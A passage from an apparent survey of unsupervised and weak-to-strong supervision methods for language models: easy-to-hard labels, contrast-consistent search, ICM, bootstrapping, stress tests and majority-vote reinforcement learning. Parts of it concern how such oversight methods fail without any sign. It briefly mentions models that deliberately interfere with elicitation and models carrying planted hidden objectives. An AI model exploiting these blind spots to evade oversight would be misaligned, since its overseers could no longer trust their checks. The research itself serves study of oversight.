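In the main experiment, the "training" consisted of eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% (86 to 106) |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% (38 to 156) |
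| Trivia that combines several facts | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% (−21 to 165) |
| Mathematics word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% (19 to 139) |

The estimates are high, but only the first is precise, and the interval for the trivia questions includes zero. One reason is that the gap to recover was often small. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so an error of a few points in either score changes the ratio a lot.

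Easy examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On the college questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also found that if hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. If hard labels also contained twice as many errors, easy labels were better once a tenth of them were wrong.

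Burns and colleagues got weaker results with chess. Training on easy puzzles raised a model's average score, but on hard puzzles the model did about as well as the untrained model or slightly worse. In their language tasks, too, harder training examples generally gave better results, even though every label was correct.

Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If they were, a few easy examples might prompt a model to recall memorised answers. They could also test only questions for which people have reliable answers.

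Correct labels on easy replies, however many there are, cannot separate the rule "the reply is accurate" from the rule "a reviewer would judge the reply accurate", because both give the same answer on those replies. The rules differ only on hard replies, which have no labels, so which one a model adopts depends on the model. The next section describes 2026 stress tests that include a check of this kind.

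### A weak signal for a feature the model already has

Since 2024, theorists have tried to explain when a student should outperform its supervisor. In one account, pretraining gives the strong model a set of features, and the weak labels only pick out the relevant one. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for simple two-layer networks. They assume that the true reward is a sum of parts, one per task, each depending on a single direction in the input space. For the strong model, pretraining has already narrowed each task's direction to a small subspace of dimension $s$. The weak supervisor is a small network that has almost found the direction for one task.

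Under these assumptions, the number of examples the student needs to learn the direction grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the full input dimension. The student keeps its features for other tasks if they have enough neurons, whereas ordinary training on correct labels can overwrite those that resemble the target. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, neurons with a favourable starting point nearly matched the target direction within 10,000 steps, while ordinary training had not done so after 20 million.

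The proof also assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, that the strong model generates its own training inputs and nearly all of them fall in the right subspace, and that the target task's reward is symmetric, so a value and its negative earn the same amount. In the theorem, the supervisor's error limits the student's accuracy on the target task. The student outperforms the small supervisor overall because it keeps abilities the supervisor never had. The theorem explains how a weak signal can be enough to elicit a feature, but not how a student corrects the supervisor's mistakes.

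### What pretraining contributes

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the student's starting point. They also treat the intended concept as a hidden direction, and they assume that it is hard, meaning that the answer has no simple linear or quadratic trend. They represent pretraining by data that vary most along one direction, which partly matches the hidden one. The supervisor must do better than chance, and its bias must stay below a fixed limit $\phi$.

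In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has a correlation of only about 0.01 with any particular target. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student starting there learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A student that starts close enough to the truth is in a better position. If $D$ is its distance from the true direction, training pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least

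$$\mu D^2 - \phi D,$$

where $\mu$ depends on the concept. This is positive as long as $D$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the student improves at first and may then stall because of the supervisor's bias.

The inequality doesn't by itself guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor. Copying the supervisor exactly would fit the weak labels perfectly, so training would not move a student already at the supervisor's position. If that position is in the favourable region, the guarantee stops holding at a point no closer to the truth than the supervisor. The student's advantage must then come from something else, most plausibly pretraining that starts it closer to the truth than its supervisor.

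The proof works only in a narrow region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the truth for three typical networks, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved during pretraining. Early in pretraining, students failed to beat their supervisors, but they began to do so after a fairly abrupt transition. This fits the theory, though many other things about a model change during pretraining. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theorists have found weak-to-strong generalisation without pretraining in special cases, and they limit their claim to language models.

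### Which supervisor to learn from

A student may also avoid some mistakes because it is unable to reproduce them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, such as a frozen network with a trainable final layer. In the simplest case, the student inherits whatever part of the supervisor's error its features can express and filters out the rest:

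$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{inherited} + \text{filtered}, \qquad \text{student's error} = \text{floor} + \text{inherited}.$$

The floor is the error that would remain if the student trained on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the floor. Suppose the supervisor's error of 5 has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the floor is 2. The student's error is 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, but if it filters out the smaller part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

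So the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher, and a supervisor's value depends on the student. Unlabelled data can't show which supervisor is the better teacher, as another of Li and Cai's examples shows. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the student see only $u$ and $z$. One supervisor predicts $2u + z + v$ and the other predicts $-2u + z - v$. The truth could be $u/2 + v$ or its negative, and the unlabelled data would be the same in both cases.

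| Squared error | Truth is $u/2 + v$ | Truth is $-u/2 - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, both supervisors' predictions and both trained students are the same in the two cases. But the student should weight supervisor 1 by 5/8 and supervisor 2 by 3/8 in the first case, and the reverse in the second. Without correct labels, any method for choosing the weights does badly in at least one case, much as no method could serve both support companies with the same marks.

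A few correct labels are enough to settle the choice. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the student. It depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, which is always smaller than the number of supervisors. The support company could therefore keep its cheap reviewers and pay an expert to check a small sample of replies to decide how much to trust each reviewer. The result doesn't extend to fine-tuning a whole network, because the network's predictions then no longer depend linearly on the labels.

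### Whether people err as small models do

The most serious objection to these experiments is that a small model's mistakes may be easier to override than a person's. Large language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what a reviewer would say, including the reviewer's mistakes. None of the students in the 2023 experiments had practised predicting the answers of small models, and the larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes. By Li and Cai's reasoning, a student that can express a reviewer's mistakes will inherit them.

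Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it with labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the student did far better than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on it. Students also picked up the error quickly when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn.

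The most extreme test added the weak supervisor's label to the text of each question, so that the student could copy it directly. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5%, with a large uncertainty, when the confidence term was used.

The support company's reviewers probably resemble these unfavourable cases. A reviewer who marks confident, wrong replies as good makes a mistake that follows a simple, visible rule, and a student can learn that rule as easily as it can learn to spot long questions.

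Burns and colleagues have a better answer to a related objection, that the students had already seen people perform many of these tasks well during pretraining. They took image networks pretrained on unlabelled pictures and trained a final layer on labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the best student was 64.2% accurate, and that student's ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling without having seen any labels in pretraining. The experiment doesn't address whether students imitate human mistakes.

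On imitation, they reply that researchers can improve the design by replacing the small model with any supervisor they like. They suggest checking whether the results hold when third-graders supervise the strongest models.

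## Experiments with no labels: a model's own judgements made consistent

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's labels may have done little more than elicit a concept the student already had. If so, researchers might be able to leave the labels out. They can have a pretrained model judge many examples, then search for the most consistent set of judgements. If the model already has the intended concept, a consistent labelling may bring it out.

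The theorems on unlabelled data allow this if something links the inputs to the labels. A pretrained model can provide that link because it has learned from text in which people call replies accurate, rude or wrong. But a consistent labelling may not be the intended one. The rules "reward accuracy" and "reward confidence" would each label all 1,000 support replies without contradiction.

### Contrast-consistent search

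Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's judgements in its activations instead of its output. Training can teach a language model to output falsehoods, for instance by imitating common misconceptions, while its activations still carry information about what is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels:

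1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true.

If the probe gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for that pair is

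$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this term alone, a probe could output 0.5 for every statement and have zero loss. The second term raises that probe's loss to 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The loss doesn't determine which side is "true". A probe that separates true from false answers perfectly has the same loss if it calls every true answer false and every false answer true. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the higher accuracy, so they did use the true labels to decide which side was "true". They also describe a way to decide this without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

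The researchers tested six models on ten data sets, each with equal numbers of the two answers, and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to a 50/50 split, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and training on true labels. Its accuracy also depended less on how the researchers worded the question.

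In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each real one. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would be expected if CCS detects what the model has learned about the answer rather than what it is about to output. But the false examples did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes largely from one model.

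### Other features with the same loss

The argument for CCS is that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions will do. Call the property $h$, with $h(q) = 1$ if question $q$ has it and 0 if not, and take a probe with

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

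The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. If the question is "Is this a good reply?", a probe that outputs yes for confident replies and no for hedged ones has the same perfect score as a probe that detects accuracy. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows how to turn any probe into one that makes any other set of predictions without changing the loss.

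These theorems do not show that a simple probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. Both depend on the model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means clustering.

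In the first experiment, all three methods did well at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means had mostly sorted the texts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes had too, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting points.

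The second experiment replaced the random word with a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A probe could do this without representing anyone's beliefs, by checking whether Alice's stated opinion matched the answer in the contrast pair. The third experiment made that shortcut harder by not giving Alice's view of the text. The prompt explained only that she dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for company texts, though PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

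CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The contrast pairs, which both methods use, may therefore matter more than the consistency loss.

Burns suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

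### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) looked for a stronger requirement than consistent judgements of a statement and its negation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole data set so that the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others.

Let $D$ be a data set with inputs $x_i$ and proposed labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

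$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to one label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. Take four support replies. If the labels follow accuracy, the model might give each one a 90% probability on the basis of the other three, for a total of −0.42. If somebody assigned the labels at random, the model can do no better than about 50% for each, for a total of −2.77. A high score means that the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up.

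"All of these are good" is also a single rule, and it makes every label easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$. Two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be correct, and reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is better than A. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The weight $\alpha$ was usually 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions quite weak. Raising one label's probability from 90% to 95% adds 2.7 to $U$, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2 (the sum counts each pair twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so they repaired these directly during the search.

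Two thousand yes/no labels have $2^{2000}$ possible combinations, far too many to try. The search goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. Unlabelled examples that bear on a labelled one, such as a second answer to the same problem, are much more likely to come up. The search can also return to examples that already have a label.
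3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the best one.
5. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines.

The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 at the first step, but only a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from getting stuck with its first guesses. Once the search ends, researchers fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

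### Accuracy against known labels

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on test questions after they learned from different kinds of label. The CCS column gives the accuracy of the best CCS probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Known labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
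| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

On the mathematics and TruthfulQA tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on true labels. Wen and colleagues say they first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the method on a file with the labels removed, and one of them separately reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

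The Alpaca comparison is less impressive than it looks because each "known" label was one person's opinion, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM beat labels from single annotators, but the result doesn't show how it would compare with more careful labels.

The blog task comes closest to a case where people cannot supply good labels. Wen and colleagues had five people guess which post in each pair a man had written, and their guesses were right 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time using its own labels. The bloggers had reported their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

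*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for that data set used the true labels, requiring two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. If one answer is obviously false, the rule therefore determines the labels of all the other answers to that question. The flaw probably explains only part of the result, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues turned off the consistency check. The check was essential on Alpaca, where the search without it almost always ended with the same label for every example.

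When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search can revise earlier labels. In another experiment, models learned less from labels with random errors than from ICM's labels, even though both sets were equally accurate. ICM's errors are probably ones that the model would make anyway, so learning from them does little extra harm.

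### Salience and the poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and the hidden rule was that this poem was better. The task description asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because a model trained on ordinary text learns no connection between a poem's quality and whether it mentions the sun.

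ICM can elicit only salient concepts, the ones a model picks out readily without being told which to use. These include ordinary notions such as truth or helpfulness, but not a customer's private taste. Likewise, if the support company wanted replies to mention its loyalty scheme, it would have to say so in the task description or provide labels.

Moral judgements are a less obvious case, because people disagree about them, though they also write about them constantly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests ICM on four open models. On a sample of everyday moral judgements from Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, which was better than the chat versions of those models achieved when asked directly. On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM did best on common-sense morality, where the smallest Llama model's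 accuracy rose from 65% to 86%, and worst on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, where the same model's accuracy rose from 52% to 60%.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with crowd workers. ETHICS used workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and discarded the scenarios on which they disagreed. The results show that the models' pretraining data contain these shared judgements in a form that ICM can elicit. They provide little evidence about contested questions, which may have no single salient answer.

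Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how consistently the models affirm human rights, using 8,094 statements that combine 38 rights with 213 identities. ICM made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with 11.97% for the pretrained models and 9.85% for the chat versions. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because mutual predictability tends to favour uniform labels, and labelling every statement "true" would presumably score perfectly on such a test.

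### An assistant trained without human preference labels

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a general assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Their single description of the goal was that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. They then used the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning on 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

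The pairs were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers instead split the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one, and used that model to relabel the remaining part. When two labels contradicted each other, they used the more confident prediction to set both. The relabelling was similar to how the robot-arm experiments handled missing rewards.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. But the grader was another of the company's reward models, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than how well the assistants serve users. The grader would favour the assistant that learned from a Claude model's own judgements if Claude models share certain preferences, and the other assistant if human labels from production also shaped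 the grader.

In a direct comparison of reward models trained on 5,000 examples, the Sonnet-based model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. It reached 66% on two especially hard test sets, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. ICM did better than human supervision when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and by 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

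People still wrote the goal and selected the pairs, and Wen and colleagues say that people would also have to check whether the model interprets a written goal as they intended.

### Simpler methods that do about as well

Shrivastava and colleagues, one of whom also worked on ICM, investigated which parts of it matter. They measured how much each method closes the performance gap between asking a pretrained model directly and giving it true labels.

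The simplest method put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Random labels contain no information about the concept, yet this closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Seeing examples apparently helps a pretrained model recognise the type of question and the expected form of the answer. Much of the improvement from true labels on these tasks therefore doesn't come from learning the concept.

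A slightly better method is bootstrapping. The model first labels some examples with no help, then labels others with eight of those guesses in its prompt, and finally answers the test questions with 128 of the newer labels in its prompt. When the researchers also removed contradictions after each round, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompts and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. That roughly matches ICM without computing mutual predictability.

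Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM rescores every labelled example whenever it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of the number of examples. On the same hardware, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce some of the ICM results with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The team also found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts may have lowered some of the published scores.

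None of these results held for larger data sets. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, true labels raised accuracy by about ten points. Unsupervised methods raised it less, usually not at all, or made it collapse to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a larger training run teaches the model new things, whereas a small one mostly elicits what it can already do. Unsupervised methods can help only with eliciting existing abilities.

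### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason why such different methods reach similar results. They define the coherence of a labelling as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

$$\log_2 \big[ P(y_1 \mid x_1) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x_2, y_1) \cdot P(y_3 \mid x_3, y_1, y_2) \cdots \big].$$

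The model labels the first example alone, the second given the first, and so on. A labelling is highly coherent if the model could store it in few bits. According to Qiu and colleagues, bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence, and ICM maximises a variant in which every label depends on all the others.

A labelling can score fairly well on mutual predictability, ICM's measure, because each label makes the others more likely, even if the model gives the set as a whole a low probability. Suppose a model gives a 97% probability to labelling two disputed support replies by accuracy, 2% to labelling both by confidence, and 0.5% to each mixture. Once one label follows confidence, the model gives the other an 80% chance of doing so too (2 out of 2.5). Mutual predictability, here the product of the two conditional probabilities, is 0.64 for the confidence labelling and 0.99 for the accuracy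 labelling. Their joint probabilities are 0.02 and 0.97.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case in which a learner has some correct labels and also favours coherent labellings. The guaranteed accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that generates the true labels, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. For learning with no labels, they offer a conjecture instead of a proof. The theory assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models.

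On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, so the method's success depends on what the model learned there. If people usually praise confident replies, "good" may mostly mean "confident" in the pretrained model, and making the labels more coherent would make them follow confidence more closely.

### Stress tests with salient wrong features

The benchmarks for ICM and CCS are convenient because truth is the most salient feature, the two answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets that each lack one of these properties. They tested prompts with bootstrapped labels, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on correct labels for simple comparisons of numbers. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it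 takes less compute and is about as accurate.

For the first challenge, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random:

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
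- When one solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The order is what one would expect if salience decides the outcome, since an expert's opinion is probably a more prominent feature than grammar.

They also used political statements with two independent labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the truth labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still followed political leaning. The result was similar for online comments. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapping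 matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

These tests bear on the support company's plan to collect correct labels for easy replies only. The easy-to-hard probe had learned from only correct labels, but it too lost accuracy when a professor's opinion was present and followed political leaning on questions about facts. Other rules also fit the correct easy labels, so those labels did not exclude them. The test is severe because comparisons of numbers have little in common with political statements, and closer examples would probably have helped more.

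### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

The training data for a real task may contain very few examples of one kind, which is a particular problem for CCS. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on mathematics when the training set contained only correct solutions. With only wrong solutions, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, who do not explain it.

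The next experiments used safe and malicious command sequences, with training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so random guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that used the training set scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use that set, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

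The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively right answer, such as what the law on gun ownership ought to be. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims. Let $G$ be the scores for mathematics, $P$ the scores for political claims, and $X$ an equal mixture of the two. The relative confidence is

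$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Relative confidence is close to 1 if the political scores cluster around the middle and 0.5 if the political and mathematics scores look the same. Some methods ranked mathematics solutions well, with a score above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence of 0.6 or more. Their scores were about as confident on political questions as on arithmetic. This data set is rather artificial, and some methods separated the scores by subject instead of by truth.

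Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One trains a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones together, in the hope that the easy labels will exclude the wrong features. The other combines up to 256 probes, in case the most salient feature is wrong but a less salient one is right. The remedies generally helped with some distracting features and not others. Ensembles built from PCA directions were the only methods that followed the facts more closely than political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, because CCS can pick the wrong salient feature. When Canavan and colleagues added the professor's opinion, this method gave no appreciable improvement over the original CCS.

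The tests did not cover fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training, or models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation. A later section describes models in which researchers planted hidden objectives. The tests also used true labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which gave these probes some help.

### Failures that give no sign

Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method can fail without anyone noticing. These methods are most useful where nobody has true labels, which are the usual means of detecting failure. A low CCS loss does not rule out failure, since a probe for any feature can have one. A high ICM score shows that the labels follow some rule the model can pick up, but it may not be the intended rule.

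Without true labels, a user also could not tell when to stop ICM's search before the accuracy of its labels collapses, or which wording of a prompt works best. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, accuracy on TruthfulQA improved when the prompt told a fictional professor to interpret each question literally.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. Good results on mathematics problems would be little evidence that the method works, and the first sign of failure might be a catastrophe. They recommend testing on data with the difficulties a real task is likely to have, but add that a real task may have other difficulties too.

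Suppose the support company runs ICM on its 1,000 replies and gets labels that mark confident replies good and hesitant ones bad. The labels would be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another, and they would look sensible to a manager who read through them, but only 706 would be right. Somebody who checked the facts in 30 random replies would find about nine wrong labels. However, if the wrong labels are all on long refund disputes that no reviewer can untangle, this check would not reveal them.

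## Reinforcement learning on a model's own signals

ICM labels a fixed data set before training. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for each answer it writes during training, so the source of the reward changes along with the model.

To train a model on mathematics, developers usually start from an answer key. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the question has no effect on the model. Without a key, developers need another signal that differs among the answers in a group. Researchers have tried the group's majority answer, the model's confidence and the entropy of its output.

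### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning because it trains a model on the questions of a test without the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer stands in for the key. If $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \text{the most common of } a_1, \dots, a_{64}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

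The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training for four small open models. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
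| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, training on the majority answers worked nearly as well as training on the correct ones. A model trained on one benchmark's test questions also improved on the other benchmarks.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$ each time, independently. A vote of nine is right with probability

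$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}.$$

This is about 73% if $p$ is 60%, and about 27% if $p$ is 40%. More votes widen the difference. With 65 votes, the figures are about 95% and 5%.

Training a model on its own majority vote strengthens whatever answer it already favours, right or wrong. If each round moved the model all the way to the accuracy of its vote, a model that started at 60% accuracy would go to 73% and then 94%, while one that started at 40% would go to 27% and then 6%.

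A model's average accuracy before training isn't enough to predict whether training will raise or lower it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Training pushes the first half towards 100% and the second towards 0%, so the average falls towards 50%. If the two halves instead start at 60% and 10%, the average rises from 35% towards 50%.

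When many answers are possible, the right one can win with a small share of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers. But the majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A reward can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts produce 12 once, 15 twice and seven other numbers once each. The majority answer is 15, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly earn 0.

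Despite the 92%, training still pushes the model towards a wrong answer on this question, because only the two 15s earn a reward. The gains probably come from questions where the vote is right, with some of what the model learns there carrying over to the others. In line with this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AMC ended up more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote, which it could not have achieved by sharpening its answers to each question separately.

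Lucky hits are impossible when the model makes a yes/no judgement. If the support company's model tends to mark a hedged but accurate reply as bad, the vote will probably be "bad", and every reward for judging that reply will then be wrong. Systematic errors are a problem in mathematics too. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority answer to a complex question may reflect a consistent bias, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round. The second paper checks answers with a tool, which adds evidence from outside the model.

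### Rewarding confidence

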